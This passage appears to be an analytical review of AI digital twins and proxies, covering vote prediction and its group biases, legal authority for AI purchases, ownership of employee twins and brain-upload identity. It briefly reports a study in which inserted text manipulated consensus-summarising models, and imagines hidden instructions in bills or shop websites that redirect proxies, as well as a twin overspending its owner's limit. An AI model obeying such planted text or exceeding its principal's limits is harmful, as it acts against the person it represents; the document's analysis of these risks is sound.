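The errors of current models seem to be of this second kind. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model predict the votes of thousands of Americans in three presidential elections from their demographics, ideology and interest in politics. For 2020, both models were right about 85% of individuals, and their predicted overall vote shares were off by 3.1 and 1.4 points. This was easier than voting on bills, because there were only two candidates and the models knew each person's ideology.

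The errors for particular groups were much larger. Both models overestimated the Democratic share among Native American voters by more than 13 points, although the sample included only 89 of these voters. In all three elections, both models overestimated how Republican men were. The gap between men and women in Claude's predictions was about three times its real size.

Taking a majority vote across five runs didn't correct Claude's mistakes, because it gave the same answer every time for more than 99% of people. Telling Claude not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community roughly doubled its error for Native Americans in 2020. Leaving gender out of the profiles worked better, cutting Claude's largest gender error by 42% without a significant loss of accuracy, so a twin that knows more about someone doesn't necessarily represent their group more fairly.

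### Does a choice of suppliers help?

Hidalgo's marketplace is partly meant to address shared bias, and Gudiño and colleagues also hoped that competition between suppliers would reduce the risk of manipulation. They want to avoid what *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) calls "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same model. But different models can make the same mistakes. Qi and colleagues' two models, from different companies, erred in the same direction about men and about people with less education. When Gudiño and colleagues let their six models vote on each prediction, the majority did no better than single models. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of hiring, found that the later stages of training made models from ten families agree with each other more.

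This also weakens a well-known argument for majority rule, the Condorcet jury theorem. If 101 people each have an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If all 101 follow the same adviser, who is right 60% of the time, the majority will also be right only 60% of the time. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, doubt that proxies would think as diversely as the citizens they represent. Twins that draw on real differences between people would fall between these extremes, but Qi and colleagues' results suggest that their shared errors could still decide a close vote.

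The way votes are counted can soften the effect. *Generative AI voting* (2024) simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections and found fairer results with proportional methods such as equal shares, which gives every voter an equal part of a budget to spend on projects they support. This is promising for cities that let residents choose projects, but it can't do much for votes on a bill, which either passes or fails.

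The same study suggests using AI to represent people who abstain. That might make the result more representative, but these people haven't authorised anyone to vote for them, and they may have abstained on purpose.

### Votes without judgments

Even with better models, digital proxies would face the objection that voters are supposed to form a judgment. Lazar and Manuali argue that nobody develops civic virtue by delegating politics to an AI agent. They also object that the proposed systems extrapolate from people's answers to an initial survey, and so treat their preferences as fixed. Citizens who argue with each other sometimes change their minds, and those who lose may accept the result more easily if they have heard the other side.

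Most citizens don't deliberate about most bills now, and if Ines would never have read the water bill, her twin hasn't replaced any thinking. Hidalgo also hopes that the predictions would start debates. This is a fair reply to the concern about civic virtue, but if Ines has never thought about water policy, she may have no view for the twin to predict. The twin must then guess either what she would say if a pollster surprised her with the question or what she would think if she looked into it.

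Political theorists similarly distinguish delegates, who vote as their constituents would, from trustees, who vote for what they judge best for their constituents. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested both roles on 100 invented American voters. In the delegate role, GPT-4o and three other models predicted how each person would vote. In the trustee role, the models estimated how each result would affect the person over the short and long term, and a formula turned the estimates into a vote.

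Trustees that gave most weight to the long term moved toward expert opinion on subjects such as climate change, where experts largely agree. On contested questions they moved toward the models' own default answers. Average support for increasing immigration rose from 59% with delegates to 92% with trustees. Since the voters were invented, the study can't show which votes real people would have endorsed. But it shows how easily a model's opinions can replace a voter's when the model has to decide what is good for her. A citizen's twin can make this substitution more easily when she has thought less about a bill.

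### Suppliers, secrecy and blame

A supplier could also bias the votes deliberately, and even a small change to a popular model could affect millions of them. Someone outside the company might also be able to bias them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested models that summarise a group's opinions as a consensus statement, after one participant had inserted text designed to manipulate the model. With one Llama model, the statement took the wrong position in 57.9% of cases, and the best defence reduced this to 20.2%. Evenly divided groups were the easiest to manipulate. If a lobbyist could hide such text in a bill, every twin that read the bill would be exposed to it.

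Twins would also undermine the secret ballot, which protects voters partly by making it impossible to prove how they voted. Ines's twin would hold a prediction of her vote on every subject, and a violent husband or a suspicious employer could demand to see it. Gudiño-Rosero warns that a government that turns authoritarian could use the same records to monitor and control citizens. Keeping the data in Ines's own store protects her from a central leak but not from someone who can force her to open it.

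Citizens may not be honest with their proxies either. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models how people strategically reveal their preferences to AI representatives. If twins negotiate over a budget, for example, Ines might try to get a better compromise by exaggerating how much she wants a bus route, and her twin would then learn her bargaining position rather than her actual preference.

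When a law turns out badly, voters can ask their representative why she supported it and vote her out. If digital twins had passed the law, most citizens wouldn't know why their twins had voted for or against it, and the supplier could say that it had only predicted how people would vote. Referendums already have part of this problem, since nobody can dismiss the voters, but a person who voted for a bad law herself can at least recognise her mistake.

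Lazar and Manuali think the losing side would have little reason to accept such a result. That claim is too strong if every citizen has reviewed and approved her twin's vote, because anyone can understand a count of approved votes. But if citizens have to approve every vote, the system saves them much less attention.

### Advice, vetoes and polls

The simplest safeguard is to let the software advise and leave the voting to people. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that nearly 5% of British voters had used chatbots to help them decide before the local elections in May 2026. Voters are free to disagree with the advice, but many can still receive the same biased advice. In 2025, the Dutch data protection authority warned against using chatbots for voting advice after popular ones heavily over-recommended two of the country's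 15 parties.

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) found a similar problem in Germany. For just under 70% of voters, a language model made the same recommendation as a standard method that compares voters' views with experts' ratings of the parties. The model recommended the far-right AfD much more often than the standard method did, and hardly ever recommended two parties on the left, Die Linke and the BSW. A voter who saw only her own recommendation couldn't have noticed this pattern.

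A veto period would let twins vote provisionally and give citizens, say, a week to change their votes. This would work best on subjects people already care about. On obscure bills, the low turnout in Madrid and Chile suggests few would check. In the example where the bill failed by 48 to 52, the proxies had misrepresented 12 supporters. If one citizen in ten checked, about one of those 12 votes would change and the bill would still fail. Having the twin ask for help only when it was unsure wouldn't be reliable either, because Claude repeated its mistakes so consistently.

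Voting by digital proxy is closer to workable for shareholders than for citizens. Investment companies such as BlackRock let investors in some funds choose how the fund votes their shares, and *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) considers AI in a similar role. An investor can read a written voting policy before choosing it, which is much easier than checking hundreds of predictions. She can also sell her shares if she dislikes the results, whereas a citizen can't easily leave her country.

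A twin could follow a similar rule by copying the votes of Ines's elected representative except on subjects where she has given it clear instructions. Hidalgo points out that if every twin copied the local representative, the result would be the present system. With this default, the twin wouldn't have to guess when it doesn't know her view, and an elected person would still have to defend most of the votes.

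Still, the evidence so far supports only advisory uses. Hidalgo also recommends limiting proxies to these for now, through experimental systems that are unofficial and non-binding. Gudiño-Rosero also rejects delegating political decisions to autonomous AI, and suggests that researchers could model elected representatives from their public records if digital twins of individual citizens prove too hard to govern.

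Advisory twins also compete with ordinary polls. A random sample of 1,000 people usually gets within about three percentage points of the public's answer, without a model of every citizen. Twins could be more useful when there are hundreds of questions and only enough money to ask a few people about each, which is roughly where the Brazilian predictions helped most. A legislature that used twins should still put some of the same questions to a fresh random sample and publish how far off the twins were for each group.

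## Who is legally bound, and who controls the proxy

A twin that only advises a legislature doesn't legally bind anyone, but when a twin orders from a shop, the shop needs to know whether it has made a sale. The law on this is fairly settled and usually puts the risk on the person who uses the software. It is much less clear who controls a proxy, especially if it was trained on an employer's documents and runs on another company's servers.

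### Actual and apparent authority

American judges often consult the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of the common-law rules on agents. Under these rules, a person becomes an agent when they agree to act for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent can then bind the principal in two main ways.

A human agent has actual authority to take an action if he reasonably believes, from what the person he represents has said or done, that she wants him to take it. Suppose Gwen writes to her agent that he may accept "380 or so" for her house, and he accepts $377,000. If that was a fair reading of her words, he had authority to accept, even if she privately hoped for more.

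An agent has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal did. The agent's own assurances aren't enough. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, describes a 1917 case involving Thomas Edison's record company, which hired singers to perform live so that audiences could compare them with its recordings. The company had told its agent to offer only fees that depended on each recital's revenue, but he promised unconditional fees, as was normal for recitals. The court held the company to his promises because a singer had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit.

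In the second case, from 2006, a man bought old railway cars with a cheque for $115,757 that bounced. He had an email address at Recovery Express, so the seller tried to make that company pay. The judge refused, reasoning that otherwise even a night watchman with a company email address could bind the company.

Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If Gwen dismisses her agent at four o'clock without telling the buyer, and he accepts the buyer's offer at five, the acceptance may still bind her. His apparent authority ends only when the buyer can no longer reasonably believe that he is authorized to act for her.

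### Software as an instrument

These rules don't apply directly to digital proxies. Under section 1.04 of the Restatement and its commentary, only a person can be an agent or a principal, and a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it. DeMott compares such a program to a typewriter or a fax machine. The word "agent" is confusing here because, as Desai (2026) notes, computer scientists also speak of "software agents".

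If a delivery driver abandons his route for a personal trip and hits someone, his employer may escape liability because he was no longer doing his job. DeMott explains that a program's user has no such excuse when the program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated.

Courts and legislators have generally not let people blame their software. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A California law that took effect in January 2026 stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the system caused the harm.

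A digital twin can choose what to order, so comparing it to a typewriter is strained. The main American statute on electronic contracts, drafted in 1999, was written for programs that act only within preset limits. But its drafters noted that later programs might learn from experience and act autonomously, and they expected courts to adapt.

Some scholars would treat sophisticated programs as legal agents, which would let users disown some acts that exceeded a program's authority. An outsider can usually sue a human agent who acts without authority, but a program has no money to pay damages. The outsider would therefore bear the loss unless the program's provider had to pay. Treating the program as the user's instrument, so that its acts bind the user, seems better for now because the user at least chose to rely on it.

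### Contracts that nobody read

Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows programs to make contracts. The Massachusetts version, the General Court's *Section 14*, lets two programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. It also lets a program form a contract with a human who knows, or has reason to know, that her actions will complete the deal.

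Ines can't get out of the hospital job on the grounds that she was asleep when her proxy accepted it, because she had set the terms and the offer met them. She can still leave more easily than a buyer of goods could back out of a purchase, because most American employment is at will. Unless her contract said otherwise, she could accept the post on Friday and resign on Saturday without owing the hospital anything.

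Section 10 of the same Act protects people from some errors. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's website can cancel the order if the site gave her no chance to correct it. She must report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. But this rule covers only a person's own error when dealing with someone else's program. If her own proxy mistakenly orders 1,000, she must rely on the general law of mistake, which is usually less generous.

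The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute the actions of an automated system. If they haven't agreed, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. To identify that person, the guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

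Article 8, which countries can leave out, makes an exception. The other party can't rely on an automated action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

It is hard to predict how many countries will adopt these rules. More than 100 jurisdictions have adopted UNCITRAL's older model law on electronic commerce, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. A new Commonwealth model law is meant to help member states adopt the later texts.

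### An order for $5,000

Suppose Leila owns a café and tells her digital twin to spend up to $1,000 on chairs. The twin orders 50 chairs for $5,000 from a furniture shop, and she finds out when they are delivered.

The shop will argue that it received a valid order from Leila's account. It didn't know about her limit, and cafés do buy 50 chairs at a time. Under the instrument theory, the order is hers regardless of what she told the software. A court that applied agency law by analogy would probably reach the same result. The twin had no actual authority to spend $5,000, but Leila had given it an account and a payment card, and her secret limit would not affect the shop, just as the record company's secret limit did not affect the singers.

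The two theories can lead to different results when the principal has done less to encourage the outsider's belief. If the twin had only an email address at the café and promised that Leila would pay later, the railway-car case suggests that the shop should have checked with her. The instrument theory helps her less, because she still chose to use the software that sent the message.

Even if the order binds Leila, she may not owe $5,000. American sales law generally lets a shop resell goods that a buyer wrongly refuses and claim the difference. Suppose the shop resells the chairs for $4,600 and spends $200 on extra transport. Its loss is:

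$5,000 − $4,600 + $200 = $600

The seller could ask for its lost profit instead if it had plenty of chairs and would have made the second sale anyway. If Leila keeps all 50 chairs and uses them in the café, she owes the full price.

Leila could argue that the order was a mistake. American courts sometimes release one party from a mistaken contract, mainly if the other party caused the mistake or had reason to know about it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A shop that fills an ordinary order has no reason to suspect a mistake. But if its website contained hidden instructions for buyers' software to increase the quantity, the shop caused the mistake and Leila should be able to cancel.

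She is also in a much better position if the shop knew her limit, so telling sellers about a limit is an easy and effective form of protection. Suppose the twin first told the shop's sales bot that its budget was $1,000, and the bot sold it 50 chairs anyway. Unless the shop had grounds to think that Leila had raised the budget, it couldn't reasonably believe that the twin had authority to spend $5,000. Article 8 would probably also stop the shop from relying on the order, because it had reason to know about the mistake.

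Article 8 would protect Leila only if she couldn't reasonably have expected the order. If the vendor had warned her that its twins often overspend, the shop could argue that she should have expected it. The rule would then protect users less when their software is unreliable. This is partly reasonable, since people who ignore a warning are taking a risk, but UNCITRAL's guide accepts that users may not readily understand information about how a system works.

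It is harder to determine what the shop knew when its own software handled the sale. Singapore's highest court faced a similar problem in 2020, after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell ether at about 250 times the market rate. The judges considered what the programmer had known. The majority found he hadn't known that the other traders would be mistaken, so the exchange had been wrong to cancel the trades. Under this approach, Leila might have to prove that whoever set up the sales bot expected it to exploit buyers' mistakes. Article 8's test of what the shop should have known would be fairer to her, because her limit was in the shop's chat records.

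If Leila has to pay the shop $600, she may try to recover it from the twin's developer. A human buyer who ignored her limit would have breached his duty to stay within his authority, but a program has no duties, so she has to show that the developer did something wrong. She has a decent claim if the developer advertised reliable spending limits and the software applied her $1,000 limit to each table's chairs separately, but hardly any claim if she typed "$1,000 per table" herself.

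Even with a good claim, she may not recover much. If the developer's terms validly cap its liability at one year's fees, or $240, she still loses $360. American courts generally don't apply product liability law to purely financial losses. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to software from December 2026, covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the bill for unwanted chairs. UNCITRAL's Model Law doesn't deal with claims against providers.

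These rules are fair to the shop but rather hard on Leila. The developer is best placed to make spending limits work, but it may lose little money when they fail.

### Three claims to one twin

Dagens PS's *Skapa en AI-klon* ("Create an AI clone"), a Swedish article that draws on BBC reporting, describes consultancies that build digital twins of their staff from meetings, documents and messages. The twins answer colleagues' questions and can cover part of someone's work during parental leave. According to the article, it is unsettled whether the employee or the employer has the right to the data and the value a twin creates, and future disputes will probably shape the law.

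Maya can claim that the twin represents her and is largely made from her words. Mark Fenwick and Paul Jurcys, writing for Tech Policy Press, would give her "data dominion", under which she would own the replica even if a corporation had created it, and could exclude others from using it and share in the value it produced. Jurcys co-founded a personal-data company, so he has a commercial interest in the proposal. A more serious problem is that Maya's emails contain her clients' plans and her colleagues' opinions, and those clients and colleagues have claims to that material too.

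The agency can claim that it paid for the work. An employer usually owns the copyright in documents its employees write for their jobs, and it can keep using them after the employees leave. But owning Maya's old memos doesn't entitle the agency to present new statements as hers. Courts have also traditionally let employees take their general skills, but not trade secrets, to a new job. A twin mixes the two, because it may have learned how Maya calms a difficult client from the same emails that contain the client's prices.

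The company that hosts the twin often has the most control over it, despite having the weakest claim to it. *Illusions of Control* (Binker Cosen, 2026) describes how control over consumer replicas passes gradually from users to platforms. The platform decides what a replica may say, what it costs and when the terms change. Users can typically export the videos and audio that a replica produces, but they can't move the trained replica to another service. Someone who no longer wants the platform to train other models on her data may have to give up her replica. If she deletes it, she may be unable to check whether her data still influences those models.

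Dividing these powers makes more sense than choosing one owner. Maya should control the use of her identity, the agency should control its confidential files, and the host should have only the powers it needs to run and secure the service.

### When an employee leaves

Suppose Maya resigns to join a competitor after her digital twin has dealt with clients for two years. The agency deployed the twin, controlled its settings and benefited from its work, so under UNCITRAL's test the twin's commitments to clients were the agency's. Her resignation doesn't change that, so if the twin offers a client a discount the following month, the client can probably hold the agency to it.

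The agency should have to stop using Maya's name, face and manner on the day she leaves. Otherwise it could use an imitation of her to keep clients she was trying to win for her new employer. The agency could still keep her documents and a search tool that quotes them with their dates, much like the retriever that Marchegiani proposed for patients' records. It could also keep an assistant trained on the whole team's work, as long as the assistant didn't claim to speak for Maya.

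Maya shouldn't be able to take a complete copy of the twin either. Under the Restatement, an employee is a kind of agent, and agents may not use a principal's confidential information for their own purposes or someone else's. A copy trained on client files would take that information to a competitor. The twin is easier to divide if the software stores documents separately and looks them up when needed, because the agency can then remove its files and leave Maya the rest. If the vendor fine-tuned a model on everything together, there may be no reliable way to separate the agency's information from Maya's.

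The parties should settle all this before anyone builds the twin, while Maya can still refuse. Bonagiri and colleagues recommend separate permissions for collecting data, modelling a person, letting the model act for that person and using it for anything else. Maya could then let the agency store her emails without agreeing to a twin that outlasts her job. They also want people to be able to decline a twin without losing access to work, since otherwise Maya's consent would mean little.

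European data protection law gives people rights to see, correct and erase personal data in some circumstances. But Bonagiri and colleagues point out that these rights are hard to exercise over what a model has inferred. Maya can correct a wrong date of birth in a file, but she may not be able to find what makes her twin agree to deadlines too quickly.

### Laws about faces and voices

Several American states now have laws on digital replicas, but these mostly protect people's likenesses. Binker Cosen explains that New York's definition covers a simulation of someone's voice or likeness so close that a layperson couldn't readily tell it from the real one. California and Illinois also emphasise realism. A twin that only writes emails in Maya's style has no face or voice, so it falls outside these definitions even if it signs contracts.

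Some of these laws could still help employees. In New York and California, a contract clause that lets an employer use a replica for work the person would otherwise have done in person is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the person had no lawyer or union to negotiate it. This could protect Maya from a vague clause about a video avatar, but probably not from the same clause about a text-only twin.

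The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in the US Congress in 2025, would create a national right over a person's voice and visual likeness. Denmark's government proposed a comparable right that year, using copyright law to protect people from realistic digital imitations of their appearance and voice. Both proposals mainly cover who may make or share an imitation. If a stranger had made a video twin of Leila, laws like these might give her a claim against him. They wouldn't help her with the chairs, because she authorised the twin and her complaint is about what it bought.

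Binker Cosen proposes a broader definition, covering any lasting system that represents a real person and can produce new speech, behaviour or expression in that person's style without the person's involvement. The definition doesn't require realism or deception, so it would include Maya's email twin. Legislators would still need separate rules about which decisions the twin could make for her.

### What each remedy would fix

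Lawmakers and companies could govern proxies in several ways, but each remedy deals with only some of the four questions about who governs.

| Remedy | Who sets instructions? | Who can overrule or stop it? | Who settles disagreements? | Who answers for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of loyalty for providers | Limits the provider's own settings | No | No | Yes, if the provider was disloyal |
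| Revocable credentials | Sets outer limits | Yes | No | Shows who authorised what |
| Limits with escalation to a human | Yes | Yes | Only above the limit | No |
| Logs | No | No | Provides evidence | Provides evidence |
| Bonagiri and colleagues' proposals | Yes, through separate permissions | Yes | Yes, through a dispute procedure | Partly |

A human agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit. Without the principal's informed consent, the agent can't take a commission from a seller or act for the other side. Since a program can't owe such duties, legislators would have to impose them on its provider. The company behind Leila's twin would then have to tell her about any payments from furniture shops and get her consent to them.

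The rule against acting for both sides would matter most when one company's models represent both a buyer and a seller, as Claude did in Project Deal. The American Law Institute's rules allow a human agent to represent both if the agent deals fairly with them and tells each the relevant facts. A provider could probably still charge more for a stronger model, much as a law firm charges more for a senior partner. But it should tell customers that a weaker model may get them worse prices, because the participants in Project Deal didn't seem to notice the difference.

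Kolt (2026) identifies loyalty as one of the main problems with AI agents, along with their discretion and the information their users lack. But he warns that monitoring and enforcement may not work well when software makes decisions that nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. Leila can't tell from a delivery of chairs whether her twin favoured a shop that paid its developer or misread her instructions. A ban on commissions would be easier to enforce than a general duty of loyalty, because an auditor can find payments without interpreting the model.

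A credential is a digitally signed statement that a particular proxy may do certain things for a particular person until a set date. Leila could sign one that allowed her digital twin to spend up to $1,000 on furniture. The twin would present it with each order, and the shop's software would check that the signature was genuine and that Leila hadn't cancelled the credential. A shop that saw the limit couldn't reasonably accept an order for $5,000.

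But the twin could still order $1,000 worth of chairs from each of five shops. Each shop would see a valid credential, and Leila would probably owe all five. To prevent this, the credential would need a running total that every seller could check. A prepaid card with $1,000 on it would be simpler. Cancelling a credential works only if sellers check it at the time of each sale, because a shop that relied on yesterday's check might still have reasonable grounds to believe the twin.

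Mark Thomas's twin must instead pass decisions above a threshold to a human. Such a limit is more reliable if it doesn't depend on the model's understanding. Leila gave her limit to a language model, which misapplied it, whereas a bank can decline any payment over $1,000. Money is also a poor measure of some risks. Telling a competitor about the café's plans costs nothing, and a ten-year agreement with a coffee supplier might require no payment on the first day. The twin should therefore also pass decisions to a human if they disclose secrets or are hard to undo, whatever they cost.

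Logs would help Leila show what went wrong, including whether she typed "per table" or the software added it. Bonagiri and colleagues want logs to record the model's version, instructions and permissions, any human approvals, and the actions it took. But the developer usually keeps these records, and it may be the company she needs to sue. Binker Cosen describes a similar problem for people who suspect that a platform has misused their identity data. They need the platform's internal records to prove it, but usually have to survive an early motion to dismiss before they can get them. A proxy should therefore send its principal a copy of the log as it acts.

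Bonagiri and colleagues would require logs, revocation, labels on whatever a twin produces, independent review, and tests of whether the twin represents different groups accurately. These requirements would apply to high-risk twins, including those with a lot of authority and those an institution uses to make predictions about someone. Their dispute procedure is the most direct answer to the question of disagreement, but it would probably be too slow for a decision as urgent as Gwen's.

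They also want limits on how far powerful institutions can multiply their proxies in areas such as employment and politics. Suppose a landlord sends thousands of software negotiators to bargain with his tenants. Each one might stay within its authority, keep perfect logs and do exactly what he wants. A duty of loyalty could make things worse for the tenants, because it would require the provider to put the landlord's interests first.

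## Whether an upload inherits the original's authority

Credentials, spending limits and logs are ways to control a tool, but an upload might be a person. If it is the same person as the original, it could claim that it already owns the original's house and bank account and so needs no credential to use them.

### What exists in 2026

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines a whole brain emulation as a computer model that reproduces the internal causes of a brain's activity at a chosen level of biological detail. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. By this definition, today's digital twins are all simulations.

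To build an emulation, researchers have to record how the neurons in a living brain behave, map the connections between them, and fit a working model to the recordings and the map. Mapping destroys the brain, because researchers preserve it chemically after death, cut it into slices that are often tens of nanometres thick, and image every slice.

For humans, this work has barely started. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show the synapses between neurons is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Software identified about 16,000 cells in it, but people had fully checked only 104 of them when the map was published. Images of a whole brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take at least two trillion gigabytes. One team has run a model with 86 billion simulated neurons, as many as a human brain has, but took its wiring from coarse scans that can't show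 individual connections. Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every neuron in a living human brain may never be possible. If so, researchers would have to infer how neurons behaved from the structure of a dead brain, which nobody can do reliably yet.

Work on fruit flies is much further along. In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded one, and showed it walking, cleaning its head and eating in a virtual world. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model came from a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and others, and Eon hadn't yet released its own addition, the link to a simulated body. Shiu's model made 164 predictions about real flies, and 91% were right. But according to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) ("Can a brain be run from a map of its connections?"),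 only the pattern of connections and the number of contacts came from the map of the fly's brain. The modellers gave every neuron the same firing threshold, and used another model to predict which neurons excite their neighbours and which inhibit them.

By September, hobbyists had virtual flies playing video games. They used a new map of a male fly's central nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind these demonstrations. He found that most of the ones he could check didn't run the full loop from sensing to moving, and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

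Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, wrote in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that he expects the first human emulation in the next few decades but not in the next few years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate, but one of the institute's scientists worked on the 2025 report, so the two estimates are hardly independent.

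### The argument from continuity

Suppose someone solves these problems and also finds a way to scan a living brain without harming it. Ines has a scan on Friday. On Saturday she wakes up at home, and her upload wakes up on a server with the same memories of Friday. Ines wants to refuse a buyer's offer for her flat, but the upload wants to accept it because it needs money for server time.

Known mapping methods would have killed Ines and left only the upload. But a technician could then copy the running upload, and the two copies could have the same dispute.

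The upload might argue as follows:

1. Authority over a life belongs to the person whose life it is.
2. A person continues wherever her psychology continues.
3. Ines's psychology continues in the upload.
4. So the upload is Ines and has her authority, including over the flat.

The philosopher Eric Olson calls the idea behind this the "central dogma" of transhumanism. The upload's beliefs and wishes resemble those Ines had on Friday and were caused by them, much as her beliefs on Thursday caused her beliefs on Friday. Many philosophers think this kind of continuity makes someone the same person from one day to the next. If they are right, it is hard to see why continuity through a computer shouldn't count too.

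Whether the upload has this continuity depends on how accurate the emulation is. Current models mostly leave out the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond, and nobody knows which biological details an emulation needs. An upload that remembered Ines's whole life but had lost her caution might sell a flat she would have kept. The argument is strongest if the copy is perfect, so the discussion below assumes that it is.

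Parfit's teletransporter, a machine that copies travellers, shows why the argument appeals to people. The man who steps out on Mars remembers pressing the button on Earth, and he would be baffled to hear that he no longer owned his house. Still, Walker reports in *Personal Identity and Uploading* (2011) that most of the students and friends he asked wouldn't step into the machine, though he calls his survey extremely limited.

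Parfit then changes the story so that a new scanner records the traveller without destroying him. The traveller walks out of the cubicle while his replica is on Mars. In another of Parfit's cases, surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body, and both transplants succeed. People can survive with half a brain, so if only one transplant had succeeded, we might well think that the man had survived.

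These cases show that the premise about continuity can't be right as it stands. If the upload is the Ines of Friday, and the woman at home is also the Ines of Friday, then the upload is the woman at home. But one of them wants to sell the flat and the other doesn't, so they are two people, and they can't both be identical to one earlier person. They are two people even at the start, when they think the same thoughts, just as a thousand replicas who woke at the same moment in identical rooms, to use Walker's example, would be a thousand people.

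### Which of them was Ines on Friday?

The simplest fix is to base a person's identity on her living body or brain. On this kind of biological view, the upload is a new person with memories of someone else's life, and only Ines may sell the flat.

Walker gives several reasons to doubt such views. In one story, aliens have been replacing everyone's body with an exact copy each night to protect us from radiation. On a biological view, we would all be less than a day old, but nobody who heard the news would decide that her driving licence belonged to someone else or that she had no children to look after. In another, you will have a severe stroke tonight unless you let a healthy replica replace you, and most of the people Walker asked preferred the replica. These are decent reasons to think a person could survive without her old body. But the old body disappears in both stories, whereas Ines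 is still standing in her kitchen, and in her case nearly everyone would give the same answer as the biological view.

Walker also argues from consequences. Suppose McCoy murders Hatfield, then steps into a machine that destroys and replicates him. If the law identifies people by their bodies, the replica is a newborn who can't be guilty of anything, and murderers will have an easy escape. This is a good reason to hold the replica responsible for the crime, but a weak reason to give Ines's upload her flat, because a society could have one rule for guilt and another for property, and Ines is still around to answer for anything she did before the scan.

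People who think personal identity depends on psychological continuity often add that a person continues only if her psychology doesn't branch. According to *Delayed Fission and Personal Identity* (2013), this standard view implies that when a person divides, she ceases to exist and two new people replace her. If a computer copy counts as a branch, the technician who started the upload ended Ines's existence without physically harming her. The flat would then have no living owner, although a woman who remembers buying it still lives there. Defenders could avoid this by requiring the continuity to run through a living brain, but then an upload wouldn't be Ines even if the scan had killed her.

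Robert Nozick's solution was that a person survives as her closest continuer, as long as that continuer is close enough and nobody ties with it. The woman at home has Ines's body as well as her memories, so she is the closest continuer. If she had died in the scan, the upload would have been the closest and could have claimed the flat. If she survives but develops dementia ten years later, the upload might by then be closer than she is to Ines as she was on Friday, depending on how much weight a body gets. The upload could then claim her authority while she was still alive, which seems much too quick a way to lose control of one's home.

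David Lewis avoided the contradiction by holding that there were two people all along, who shared everything up to the scan, much as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Both of them bought the flat, so presumably both own it. But this makes the number of people who signed the mortgage depend on whether somebody ran a scan years later, even though the bank thought it was lending to one woman. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, a paper on legal and moral responsibility, rejects this "multiple occupancy" account of branching.

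Michael Cerullo thinks one person's consciousness can branch and continue in both the original and the upload. By his definition, it continues in anything that keeps at least half of that person's psychological structure. His main evidence comes from split-brain patients, whose surgeons cut most of the connections between the halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. He thinks each half then has its own stream of consciousness and that both continue the original one, but researchers disagree about whether consciousness divides in these patients.

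Even if Cerullo is right, his account can't settle who owns the flat, since it gives Ines and the upload equally good claims. He also recommends destructive scanning to people who want to live longer, because it leaves no biological branch behind to die. Ines has good reason to object to this on Saturday morning, since killing her then would be murder, however well the upload was doing.

Walker thinks the dispute rests on an ambiguity between types and tokens. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, there are twenty tokens of one type. Similarly, *Hamlet* is one play with many copies, and it survived the loss of Shakespeare's manuscript. On Walker's account, the upload is a new token of the same type as Ines, so she survives in it as a type. But the woman at home is also the same token as the earlier Ines, so he thinks a surviving original has a better claim than a replica to be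 the earlier person.

Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, agrees that a mind could be uploaded only if it were something abstract, like a book, and that a person could then have many instances, just as a book can have many copies. According to Conscious Entities' *Downloading Hauskeller*, the philosopher Michael Hauskeller objects to this comparison. He thinks people are more like readers, since two people who have the same passage of *Ulysses* in mind at the same moment don't become one person.

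For authority, the token seems to matter more than the type. A photocopy of a signed cheque has the same words on it, but the bank should pay only the original. Copies of *Hamlet* also stay the same, whereas Ines and her upload disagree about the flat by Saturday lunchtime. It is unclear how long two people who keep changing would remain one type.

Parfit thought that psychological connections, not identity, matter in survival, and the course notes *What Matters in Survival* point out that one person can have such connections to two later people. So Ines could reasonably care about the upload's future much as she cares about her own, and if she were dying, she might find its existence a great comfort.

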